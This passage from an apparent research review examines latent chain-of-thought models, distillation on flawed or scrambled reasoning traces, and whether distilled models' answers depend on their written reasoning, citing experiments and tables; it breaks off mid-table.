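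The researchers then replaced individual latent thoughts with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate values. If the values were different, accuracy fell only when they replaced the third or fifth thought. They also replaced the fifth thought with one that represented a different second intermediate value. The model then gave the answer implied by the new value much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often.

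The effect was modest partly because the question still pointed to the original answer, and the model could work out part of the solution from the question alone. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the model's states for each question over 50 versions with different numbers. Accuracy fell from 55% to almost zero. Restoring the original latent thoughts brought it back to about 20%. Latent thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, while those with different values did not help. The latent thoughts therefore helped mainly by carrying the intermediate values, but they were only part of how the model reached its answers.

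In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) searched for complete solutions in CODI and Coconut models. When the models answered school arithmetic problems correctly, every step of a valid solution appeared among the top decoded tokens 65% to 93% of the time, counting numbers in the question as available. Solutions to unrelated problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time. When the models answered incorrectly, a valid solution still appeared in 24% to 36% of cases.

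Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded values changed to match. For 93% of the correct answers from Coconut models built on GPT-2, they could decode a solution in which every step passed at least one of three such checks. For 67%, they could decode one in which every step passed all three. These checks show that the latent thoughts change with the question as a calculation would, but not that the model uses them to answer, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does.

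In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the most favourable interpretation of latent thoughts, as faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps. A linear map could turn latent thoughts into close approximations of a model's states after written steps. Small edits to an early latent thought, designed to favour a particular answer, changed 22% to 24% of answers.

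Their other results suggest less dependence. Removing all the latent thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers. Moving a full set of latent thoughts from one problem to another changed 2.5%, whereas moving a written trace changed 95%. Chang and colleagues emphasise that the moved latent thoughts often made the other problem's answer more probable, but usually not by enough to change the output. An edit designed to produce a certain answer can succeed even if the model normally makes little use of the edited vector.

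### What goes missing on longer chains

School problems rarely need more than a few steps. To study longer chains, Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a task with a known value at every step:

*sₜ* = (*sₜ₋₁* · *xₜ* + 1) mod 50

The model multiplies the current value by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate value is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22. The next step gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, so the answer is 39.

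In two-step problems like this, the intermediate value was readable at all six latent thoughts. But when the researchers changed the last input, the 4, restoring the original states at the latent thoughts never recovered the right answer, while restoring the state at the answer position did. The model seems to work out 22 in its latent thoughts, take the 4 directly from the question and combine them just before answering.

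The researchers also changed the 3 and restored one original state at a time. Restoring the state at the token that opens the latent phase recovered every answer. Restoring the first latent thought recovered about 80% of answers, and restoring the second recovered about 70%. Restoring any later one recovered none, even though the later thoughts still contained a readable 22. A possible reason is that the model keeps several copies of the value. When the researchers let the answer position read from only one of the first four latent thoughts, the model kept most of its accuracy.

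In three-step chains, both intermediate values were readable. In chains of four to 31 steps, the longest tested, only the last one or two were readable. Giving the model up to 20 latent thoughts, or more layers, did not reliably make the earlier values readable.

Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information the steps destroy. If the next input is 10, multiplying by it and dividing by 50 can leave only five remainders, so most of the earlier history no longer matters. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 lose information this way. In a long chain, the expected number of steps after the last loss is 20/29, or about 0.7. A model can therefore often find the answer from the last few steps and a rough summary of what came before.

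If the divisor is prime, such as 41, no step loses information. With such divisors, the models' accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate value became unreadable. Liang and Pan saw the same contrast in a second task, where they could directly set how many steps lost information. In this kind of compression, the model leaves out steps that have little bearing on the answer rather than carrying out every step more efficiently, and it does badly when it can't leave any out.

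Latent thoughts also pass information differently from written steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered models' reasoning on school arithmetic one step at a time and measured how the predictions changed at each later step. In models that wrote their steps, most of the effect passed from each step to the next. In models with latent thoughts, the effect often skipped several steps. Coconut often passed it directly from an early latent thought to the last, while CODI did this less.

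This is one of several differences that make it unsafe to generalise from CODI to Coconut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut on GPT-2 often stored the numbers going into a calculation as well as its result, while CODI mostly stored results. Moving Coconut to Llama reduced the share of solutions they could verify by up to 49 percentage points, but CODI's share barely changed. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) report that CODI's successive states tend to settle, whereas Coconut's states change abruptly midway. They acknowledge that only causal tests could show what this means for reasoning.

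### The same patterns without latent reasoning

If latent reasoning produces these patterns, models that don't reason this way should lack them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-2 models. One control had the same staged training as Coconut but used fixed learned tokens in place of latent thoughts, so it did not feed its own states back as inputs. On arithmetic, its thought positions contained readable intermediate values more often overall than CODI's. A model trained only to write its steps showed an alternating pattern like the one in *Scratchpad Thinking*. In every model, the order of the thought positions matched the order of the steps much less closely on later steps.

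The control also reproduced Coconut's best-known pattern, without any feedback between its thought positions. On logic puzzles about chains of categories ("every X is a Y"), the Coconut paper had reported several possible paths in the model's early latent thoughts and a growing preference for the right one later, which it interpreted as a search through many paths at once.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent thoughts, or the fixed tokens, when testing the models. The table gives accuracy (%) before and after removal:

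| Model | Logic puzzles | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokens | 95.4 to 95.6 | 26.4 to 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 to 97.8 | 35.7 to 7.7 |
| Coconut, with training stages mixed | 96.0 to 91.8 | 30.8 to 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 to 80.0 | 41.8 to 25.6 |

On the logic puzzles, the standard models did just as well without their latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same on two sets of such puzzles, while models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of those steps. The latent-thought models may carry out some kind of search while reading the question, but they don't need the latent thoughts for it.

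The arithmetic results may overstate how much latent thoughts matter, because these models never practised answering without them. Cywinski and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a single model to answer directly, with latent thoughts, and with written steps. On GSM8K it scored 36.7%, 41.6% and 42.1% respectively. Latent thoughts therefore added about five points, far less than the 25-point gap between CODI and a separate model trained only on answers. Much of that gap probably came from practice at writing steps. On an easier set of arithmetic problems, latent thoughts added almost 16 points.

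Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated this comparison with both methods. On school arithmetic, CODI's latent thoughts raised accuracy by 5.9 points with GPT-2 and lowered it by 2.4 with Llama. Coconut's latent thoughts changed it by less than a point. A model can therefore depend on its latent thoughts and still be no more accurate than if it had learned to answer directly.

Training on written steps may also explain why the intermediate values are readable. The readable values remained when Liang and Pan removed CODI's matching term, but disappeared when they also stopped training the model to write steps. Cywinski and colleagues expect that models may be harder to interpret if they learn latent reasoning without written examples.

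### Why a readable value may go unused

Later layers respond to only some of the patterns in a model's state, so the logit lens and probes can detect a value that no later layer uses. Li, Bai and colleagues saw a related gap between a model's output and a separate readout on yes-or-no questions that the model answered differently on different attempts. The output strongly favoured one answer from the early latent thoughts onwards, while the readout still showed support for both answers until the last latent thought.

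Different interventions answer different questions. Suppose a CODI model is solving the pens problem and one of its latent thoughts contains a readable 36:

| Test | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Change the question to 4 boxes | The readable value becomes 48 | The latent thought tracks the calculation |
| Remove the latent thought | The answer is no longer 31 | The model relies on something at that position |
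| Insert the latent thought from a run with 4 boxes | The answer becomes 43 | The answer depends on the stored value |
| Blur the numbers in the question and keep the latent thoughts | The answer is still 31 | The latent thoughts hold enough information for the answer |

Removal is the easiest of these tests to misread, because replacing a latent thought with zeros gives the model a vector unlike anything it normally receives, and some answers may change because of general disruption. Li, Bai and colleagues zeroed one latent thought at a time. This changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models on school arithmetic, but mostly fewer than 10% on common-sense questions. Cywinski and colleagues' replacements with matching and non-matching values are more informative, because they show that the particular number matters.

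An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have another way to reach it. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each latent thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive. On the logic puzzles, removing those directions had little effect, but strongly amplifying them changed many of Coconut's answers. They therefore argue that latent thoughts influence answers to different degrees, and that calling them simply used or unused is misleading. Extreme amplification also creates unusual states, so the result is better evidence that latent thoughts can affect answers than that they normally do.

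Latent thoughts can influence a model's answers even when they make it less accurate. The Coconut model with mixed training stages did better on arithmetic without its latent thoughts. Yet when the researchers changed the problem but kept the latent thoughts from the original, its output moved strongly back towards the original answer. Standard Coconut and CODI responded to this swap in the same way on arithmetic, but none of the models did on the logic puzzles.

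### Which tasks keep the steps

On school arithmetic problems with two or three steps, CODI follows a compressed version of the removed steps. It computes intermediate results that the trace would have contained and uses them for some answers, but it also works partly from the question. The evidence for Coconut is weaker. Its latent thoughts affect its arithmetic answers, but nobody has shown as directly as for CODI that the answers depend on the numbers stored in those thoughts. The staged-deletion model that Yu studied also seems to follow the steps in order, although only probes support this.

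In multi-digit multiplication, the model keeps the digit products but rearranges them into columns. On longer chains, CODI keeps the last one or two intermediate values and relies on the earlier ones being unimportant for the task.

For logic puzzles, the best explanation is that the model instead settles the answer while reading the question. Something similar probably happens with common-sense questions. Cywinski and colleagues' model scored 67.2% on them when it answered directly and 66.9% with latent thoughts.

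## Must the reasoning in the training traces be sound?

A model can learn from traces that contain many mistakes, as long as much of the rest of the reasoning is correct and relevant to the problem. Training can also make a model's answers more accurate while making its written steps less accurate.

A trace is sound if its steps are true and follow from one another. An unsound trace can still be faithful, as when a model writes "38, then 33" and really did compute 38. Most research on this question measures accuracy and soundness, not faithfulness. The training traces in the main studies came from another model or a program, so none of these studies tests self-distillation.

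### Scrambled rationales

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, asked why small models improve when they train on a larger model's rationales. They used rationales from Mistral-7B to train GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B on common-sense questions, such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster. Some of the small models learned to write the rationale before the answer, and others after it. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy (%) on one of the three tests.

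| Training text | Rationale before answer | Rationale after answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Same rationale, tokens shuffled | 34.6 | 69.6 |
| 15 key tokens from the rationale | not tested | 71.3 |

GPT-2 scored 63.1% when trained on answers alone. Shuffling therefore did little harm when the rationale came after the answer, but severe harm when it came before. The other students showed the same pattern. A student that answers first doesn't need its rationale at test time, so the rationale can help only by changing the model's parameters during training. A student that writes the rationale first has to produce a shuffled rationale before it answers.

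The choice of words still mattered. The key tokens were those that most affected a model's answer, such as "strength" and "throw" in the baseball example. When the researchers replaced them with 15 words similar to the answer, accuracy was only 63.8%.

These results are often cited as evidence that rationales needn't make sense, but the gains survived shuffling only when the rationale followed the answer.

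### Which errors students tolerate

Other researchers have damaged long traces that come before the answer. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a small model, on about 4,600 traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They measured average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
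|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |

They concluded that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. But the results with random digits have a less surprising explanation. If 70% of digits are random, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time (30% untouched and 7% by chance), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so the student's best prediction is still the right digit. When every digit is random, the right digit is no more common than any other, and accuracy collapses. The student may therefore have learned correct arithmetic from the traces as a whole,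 even though almost every trace contained wrong digits.

A wrong final answer is also weak evidence about the steps before it. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B on solutions to competition problems. It scored 17% after training on correct solutions written by people, 19% on a larger Gemma model's traces with wrong answers, and 23% on that model's traces with right answers. The researchers then read ten traces of each kind from each of two models. Six or seven of every ten wrong-answer traces had only minor problems. Among the right-answer traces, four of the ten from one model and two of the ten from the other were fundamentally flawed. One of these flawed traces counted some ways of choosing four courses twice but still reached the correct total of 9.

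Thoroughly bad reasoning did harm the student. The researchers had the larger model write traces full of invented formulas and false lemmas. When these made up a quarter of the training traces and the rest had right answers, the student scored 18%. When they made up all of the traces, it scored 8%, below its 12% before training. Correctness also mattered on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, where one wrong operation can spoil a solution. The student scored 36% on it after training on traces with right answers and 16% after training on traces with wrong answers.

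In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison. They had Qwen3-4B, with thinking mode off, attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They then trained some students on the 22,222 correct attempts and others on the 25,778 incorrect ones. On mathematics tests, the students trained on incorrect attempts reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct attempts.

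One student, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved from 13.1% to 34.6% on the training problems, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. The researchers argue that students mainly learn behaviours, such as dividing a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation. Their results fit that explanation, but the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of correctness. The incorrect attempts probably came more often from hard problems, which may make better training material, and many steps in those attempts may have been right.

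### When correct traces do not help

To judge steps separately from answers, researchers need traces that a program can check. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025; published at ACL 2026) used questions about supplied facts. One question was where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also working for Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace contains the time relation, "during", and the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A program also produced incorrect traces by choosing a wrong relation and an irrelevant fact. Every training example ended with the right answer, even if its trace was incorrect.

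The main students were Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. CoTemp QA contains questions about overlapping events, like the one above. MARCO QA pairs real search queries with long passages, and bAbI contains simple tests of deduction and memory for facts. The table gives answer accuracy (%).

| Test and student | Answers alone | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
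| CoTemp QA, Llama 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA, Llama 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on incorrect traces beat training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and did worse in four. Training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five. Traces were therefore unnecessary in most of these comparisons, which makes the student's tolerance of incorrect ones less surprising. The clearest gain from traces was Qwen's on MARCO QA, where correct traces helped more than incorrect ones.

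The students' own traces often didn't match their answers. After training on incorrect traces, the small Llama model answered a question about Hasratyan correctly, but its trace cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959. On bAbI, the right answer came with a flawed trace in 71.5% of cases and with a correct trace in 22.6%.

Bhambri and colleagues also report many correct traces followed by wrong answers, even after training on correct traces. The rate was up to 51.8% for Llama and 42.8% for Qwen on CoTemp QA, and about 5% for both on bAbI. The reported rates for MARCO QA are 94.8% and 93.1%, which can't be shares of all questions, because the students answered 34% and 26% of them correctly. It is safer to conclude that a correct trace did not guarantee a correct answer than to rely on the exact rates. The abstract reports that correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of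 test problems.

#### Easy to follow, hard to learn from

The researchers then compared four kinds of training trace on CoTemp QA: full traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations of them written by GPT-4o-mini, and the program's correct traces. The full R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, and the program's traces generally gave the lowest.

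Part of the reason may be that the program's traces leave out the search for the answer. One question asks where Stine Bosse worked while she was also at the company TDC. R1 compares her dates at each of the other employers with her time at TDC and finds two that overlap. The program's trace names the relation and then quotes the two relevant facts. To write it, a student has to find those facts without writing down any comparisons, and name the relation before quoting the dates it depends on. Students trained on these traces named the right relation in only 47% (Qwen) and 39% (Llama) of cases.

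Bhambri and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the traces also differed in length and style. The R1 set included only questions that R1 had answered correctly, and the study didn't show that R1's reasoning was unsound. The results therefore suggest that a sound trace can be poor training material, but not that unsound reasoning is better.

The researchers divided 100 participants into four groups and showed each group one kind of trace for the same five questions. Participants rated the program's traces more helpful than R1's for understanding why the model reached its conclusion (4.86 against 3.31 on a five-point scale) and much less mentally demanding to read (2.31 against 4.65). Summaries scored 4.53 for understanding, so a developer could train on the long traces and show users a summary.

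Some questions were meant to measure faithfulness by asking whether the reasoning had gaps or agreed with the supplied facts. But participants couldn't see how the model had reached its answer, so their ratings measure agreement with the facts and what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

### Better answers with worse medical reasoning

A medical rationale contains many claims that a multiple-choice answer doesn't test. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They collected one trace for each of 1,273 test questions before training and another after, and split each trace into steps. A language model, Kimi-K2.6, judged whether each step contained a factual error. Its prompt contained the question, the correct answer and a single step, with instructions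 to ignore the tone.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers (%) | Steps judged wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.7 | 30.6 |
| Trained on a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B | 78.8 | 41.1 |
| Trained on DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.4 | 50.3 |

The error rates exclude steps the judge was uncertain about. DeepSeek's own traces had an error rate of 17.3%, so the student didn't simply copy its teacher's mistakes.

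A clinical expert judged 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the steps, the estimated error rate was 27.4% before training, 40.7% after it, and 2.4% for the teacher. The sample was small and only one expert judged it, so the result is stronger evidence that the error rate rose than of how much it rose.

Style might have influenced the judge, because the trained student wrote smoother prose. To check this, the researchers had a model rewrite the original model's numbered steps as prose and the student's prose as numbered outlines. The gap remained, at 26.1% for the original model against 47.7% for the student. It also remained when they hid the correct answer from the judge (28.8% against 46.2%) and when they divided the traces into sentences instead of steps. Other judges found a gap in the same direction, but for one it was only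 7.7 points. The claim that half of the student's steps are wrong therefore depends heavily on the judge.

Selecting traces by their final answers wouldn't solve the problem. On the 784 questions where both sampled traces ended in the right answer, the error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

#### How the answers could improve

Training turned 159 wrong majority votes into right ones, and in 123 of these cases the right option had already been the original model's second choice. It also turned 40 right votes into wrong ones. With four options, a modest shift in the votes can change the winner. When the model gave just one answer per question, accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 76.3%.

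A student model can learn to choose the right multiple-choice answer more often without learning all the medical knowledge in its teacher's explanations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student imitates the form of an expert rationale and fills in details it doesn't know. It used cautious words about as often as before, so readers got little warning that those details might be wrong.

The effect was not universal. The next table gives accuracy for one answer per question, before and after training on a DeepSeek teacher's traces.

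| Student and subject | Accuracy (%) | Steps judged wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, medicine | 74.6 to 80.8 | 31.5 to 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, medicine | 81.8 to 84.2 | 22.8 to 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 66.8 to 73.6 | 31.2 to 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B, medicine | 48.6 to 67.6 | 56.5 to 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, school science | 92.6 to 94.6 | 9.2 to 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 92.4 to 92.6 | 6.7 to 11.3 |

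Mistral-7B started with much weaker medical reasoning, and the traces improved both its answers and its reasoning steps. In school science, the rationales were short and closely tied to the answers, and the student had little room to improve. Errors did rise in mathematics, but the teacher's traces (8.8% errors) were worse than the student's own. The strongest evidence therefore comes only from medicine, and from students that can sound like an expert but still get details wrong.

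The audit measured only soundness, but a further test bears on faithfulness. The researchers stopped each trace at successive steps and measured the probability of the answer the model would eventually give. Before the first step, this probability was 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the trained one, which also settled on its answer slightly later. So although the reasoning became less sound after training, there was no sign that the model had become more likely to choose its answer before reasoning.

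### Text that helps without being true

A false or meaningless trace can still help a model compute, because the model performs a new round of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the internal states from earlier ones. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained models to solve two hard algorithmic tasks by writing rows of dots before the answer. They couldn't solve the tasks when they answered immediately. But learning to use the dots was difficult and required detailed supervision.

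Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots in their older assistant model, but some recent models do benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model's accuracy on one addition task rose from 54% to about 72% with 100 to 500 filler tokens. The filler helped when it came between the question and the answer, but not when it came before the question.

If traces helped only by adding computation, any text of a suitable length should work. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 124 million parameters, each trained from scratch on artificial word problems whose traces a program can check step by step. Training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23. The table gives answer accuracy (%).

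| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 27.8 |
| Swapped with those of other problems | 81.7 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%. Swapped traces were worse than no traces on familiar problems and did not help on hard ones, so extra text alone gave no advantage here. Scrambled traces did help. On problems with exactly 15 operations, the model trained with 30% scrambling scored 74.9%, while the model that wrote no trace scored 24.7%. None of the traces from the model trained with scrambling passed the checker, but the scrambled part still contained the names and numbers from the problem, which the model could use later.

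Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) got a different result with mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained models from scratch on traces that recorded a search algorithm's steps. Swapping the traces between mazes left accuracy about the same and improved it on unfamiliar types of maze. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy further without consistently making the traces more valid. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), from the same research group, argues against interpreting such text as a record of reasoning. The two tasks may differ because a maze solution is itself a long list of moves, so the model can keep computing while it writes the answer, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number.

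Training a model only on valid traces doesn't guarantee that it will write valid ones. Puduppully and colleagues found that a model trained this way wrote invalid traces for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, and for 31.6% on problems with 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no errors in form or arithmetic. They had other errors, such as using the wrong quantity in a step, which a reader could notice only by comparing the trace with the problem.

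Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that an invalid trace doesn't show that the model failed to reason internally. The trace might also influence the answer through information that readers can't see, like the hidden code that Lanham and colleagues looked for.

### When a model writes its own training traces

Of these experiments, Yu and colleagues' came closest to self-distillation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on incorrect attempts by Qwen3-4B, a further-trained version of the same model. Their success suggests that a model might also learn from its own failed attempts, but Qwen3-4B had already learned skills that the base model lacked.

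A model's own traces should at least be easy for it to learn from. Chandra and colleagues had the larger Gemma model paraphrase human-written solutions, which brought the wording slightly closer to what the students would write. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter student and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter one. This supports their view that familiar wording can matter as much as correctness.

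However, a model's own mistakes may be more harmful than random ones. Random errors in different traces can cancel out, but a model tends to repeat its errors. If it usually writes 38 for 3 × 12, training on its own traces will reinforce that error. Keeping only traces with correct answers removes many such errors, but *Hint Tuning* reports that this filter mostly discards long, exploratory traces on hard problems, which may be useful for training.

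A correct final answer is not enough either. Lee and colleagues' student models lost accuracy after training on traces that the same model had written when shown the answer, and *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) also found that consistently revealing the answer made results worse.

The medical problem might be milder in self-distillation, because the teacher has no medical knowledge that the student lacks. The smaller rise in errors with the weaker teacher fits this idea but doesn't establish it. The problem could return if the teacher's prompt includes a worked solution, because the student would then learn to make claims that it can't support from the question alone. Researchers could test this by repeating the step-by-step audit on a student trained by a copy of itself, with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt.

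## Does a distilled model's answer depend on the reasoning it writes?

A distilled model's answer usually depends at least in part on the reasoning it writes. When researchers change that reasoning, the answer often changes too, and some tests suggest that distilled models rely on their written reasoning more than other models do. But a model that relies on its written reasoning may still leave out a hint that influenced it, or repeat an answer it was already likely to give instead of using the document it was given. The distilled models in these studies learned from larger models, mostly from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so the results may not apply to self-distillation.

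### Why imitation can't guarantee dependence

A training set shows a student which answer follows each trace, but not what the answer should be if the trace were different. Suppose the set contains the pens question with the trace "36, then 31" and the answer 31. A student could fit this example equally well by learning to take the 31 from its trace, or by learning to write the trace and separately get 31 from the question.

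More exactly, suppose student *f* gives an answer *y* the probability p_f(*y* | *x*, *r*), which depends on the trace *r*. Student *g* writes the same traces but ignores them when it answers. If each training question *x* comes with one trace *rₓ*, we can define *g* by

p_g(*y* | *x*, *r*) = p_f(*y* | *x*, *rₓ*) for every trace *r*

On the training examples *r* is always *rₓ*, so the two students have the same loss. They differ only when someone changes the trace. If the trace for the pens question is changed to "38, then 33", *f* may answer 33, while *g* still answers 31. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent result for documents instead of traces in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about rationales that a model writes for itself in *From Observation to Intervention*, and call the problem observational equivalence.

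Collecting more correct traces for each question doesn't help distinguish a student that uses its trace from one that ignores it. Every trace of the pens question that passes a correctness filter ends in 31, so both students can fit them all. The filter removes wrong attempts, such as "38, then 33" with the answer 33. Those would distinguish the students, because one that ignores its trace can't predict both 31 and 33 from the same question.

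Ye and colleagues propose a stricter filter for rationales used as prompt examples. It keeps a rationale only if the same method solves similar problems with different numbers. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, this filter kept 53% of the rationales, while checking the answers alone kept 91%. The filter selects methods that generalise, but a model can write a general method without using it.

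By this argument, imitation can't guarantee that a student's answer depends on its written steps, though it still may. To behave like *g*, a student has to find the answer without using those steps, and small models often can't do that on hard problems. Taking the last number from the trace is much easier. We should therefore expect the answer to depend more on the written steps when a student can't solve the problem directly.

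### How answers change over the course of a trace

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each model's answers before and after it wrote a reasoning trace, using five multiple-choice tests, mostly of common sense and analytical reasoning. Three models distilled from R1 changed their initial answer in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The distilled models often corrected an initial mistake, and their confidence in the final answer often rose sharply near the end of the trace.

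Part of this difference arises because the students were much less certain before they reasoned. Many of their initial answers may have been little better than guesses. Instruction-tuned models often reached similar final accuracy while changing far fewer answers. The students needed their traces more, but those traces didn't necessarily contain better reasoning. The comparison also doesn't show which parts of a trace changed the answer.

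*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters distilled from R1. Reasoning raised their accuracy on competition mathematics by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the full R1. As the distilled models wrote their answers, some attention heads in the middle layers followed the reasoning trace from beginning to end, often stopping near words like "wait".

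One of these heads helped explain a mistake by the smallest student. The correct simplification of an expression was 6*r*² − 4*r* − 24, but the student wrote in its trace, without justification, that the constant was 0, and it left out the −24. At that point, the head attended strongly to an earlier remark that the *r*³ term was 0, so the student had apparently confused the two terms.

Attention weights show which tokens a model attends to, but not whether those tokens affect its answer, so the researchers also used patching. They paired questions such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They then copied the model's state at the token where one trace gave its conclusion into the run for the other question. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch to the other answer, the largest effect was about 0.5. The trace's conclusion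 therefore strongly influenced the answer, but the question and the rest of the text also mattered. Because the patched token stated the conclusion, the result doesn't show that the answer depended on the reasoning steps before it.

### Changing the conclusion or a single step

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, replaced the conclusion at the end of a reasoning trace and checked whether the model's answer matched the new one. The new conclusion either simply stated that another option was correct or briefly argued for it. The table shows how often the answer matched the new conclusion on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on factual questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

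| Model | GPQA (%) | MMLU facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 7B | 39.7 | 78.3 |
| R1 student, 8B | 43.5 | 57.3 |
| R1 student, 14B | 46.4 | 64.6 |
| R1 student, 32B | 40.8 | 81.8 |
| R1 student, 32B, after reinforcement learning (Skywork-OR1) | 29.9 | 49.6 |
| QwQ-32B, trained with reinforcement learning | 19.5 | 13.4 |

The most informative comparison is between the 32-billion-parameter student and Skywork-OR1, which is the same student trained further with reinforcement learning. That training made it less likely to follow the altered conclusion. The traces in this test came from R1 and Qwen3-32B, so R1's students might have followed them partly because they resembled their training data. But on GPQA, the students also followed altered conclusions more often than the other models when each model used its own traces.

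Reasoning models usually write a short explanation between the trace and the final answer, and this explanation can change the answer. On GPQA, the 32-billion-parameter student followed a bare false conclusion 17% of the time when it could explain its answer first, and 40% of the time when it had to answer immediately. Its answer therefore depended on both the trace and the explanation that followed.

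Xiong and colleagues also inserted false steps earlier in the trace, for example by swapping the labels of the options. They counted a response as faithful if the model explicitly corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. On GPQA, the models distilled from R1 responded faithfully 46% to 58% of the time. The larger ones did so more often, but reinforcement learning made little difference.

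Some reasoning steps affect the answer much more than others. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled the reasoning of two models distilled from R1, starting from different sentences, and measured how far each sentence shifted the answer. It concludes that sentences that organise the reasoning matter more than individual calculations, so a test that changes one calculation may miss the part of the trace that the answer depends on.

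#### Harder tasks, stronger dependence

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in a correct solution, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
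| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1 student, 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

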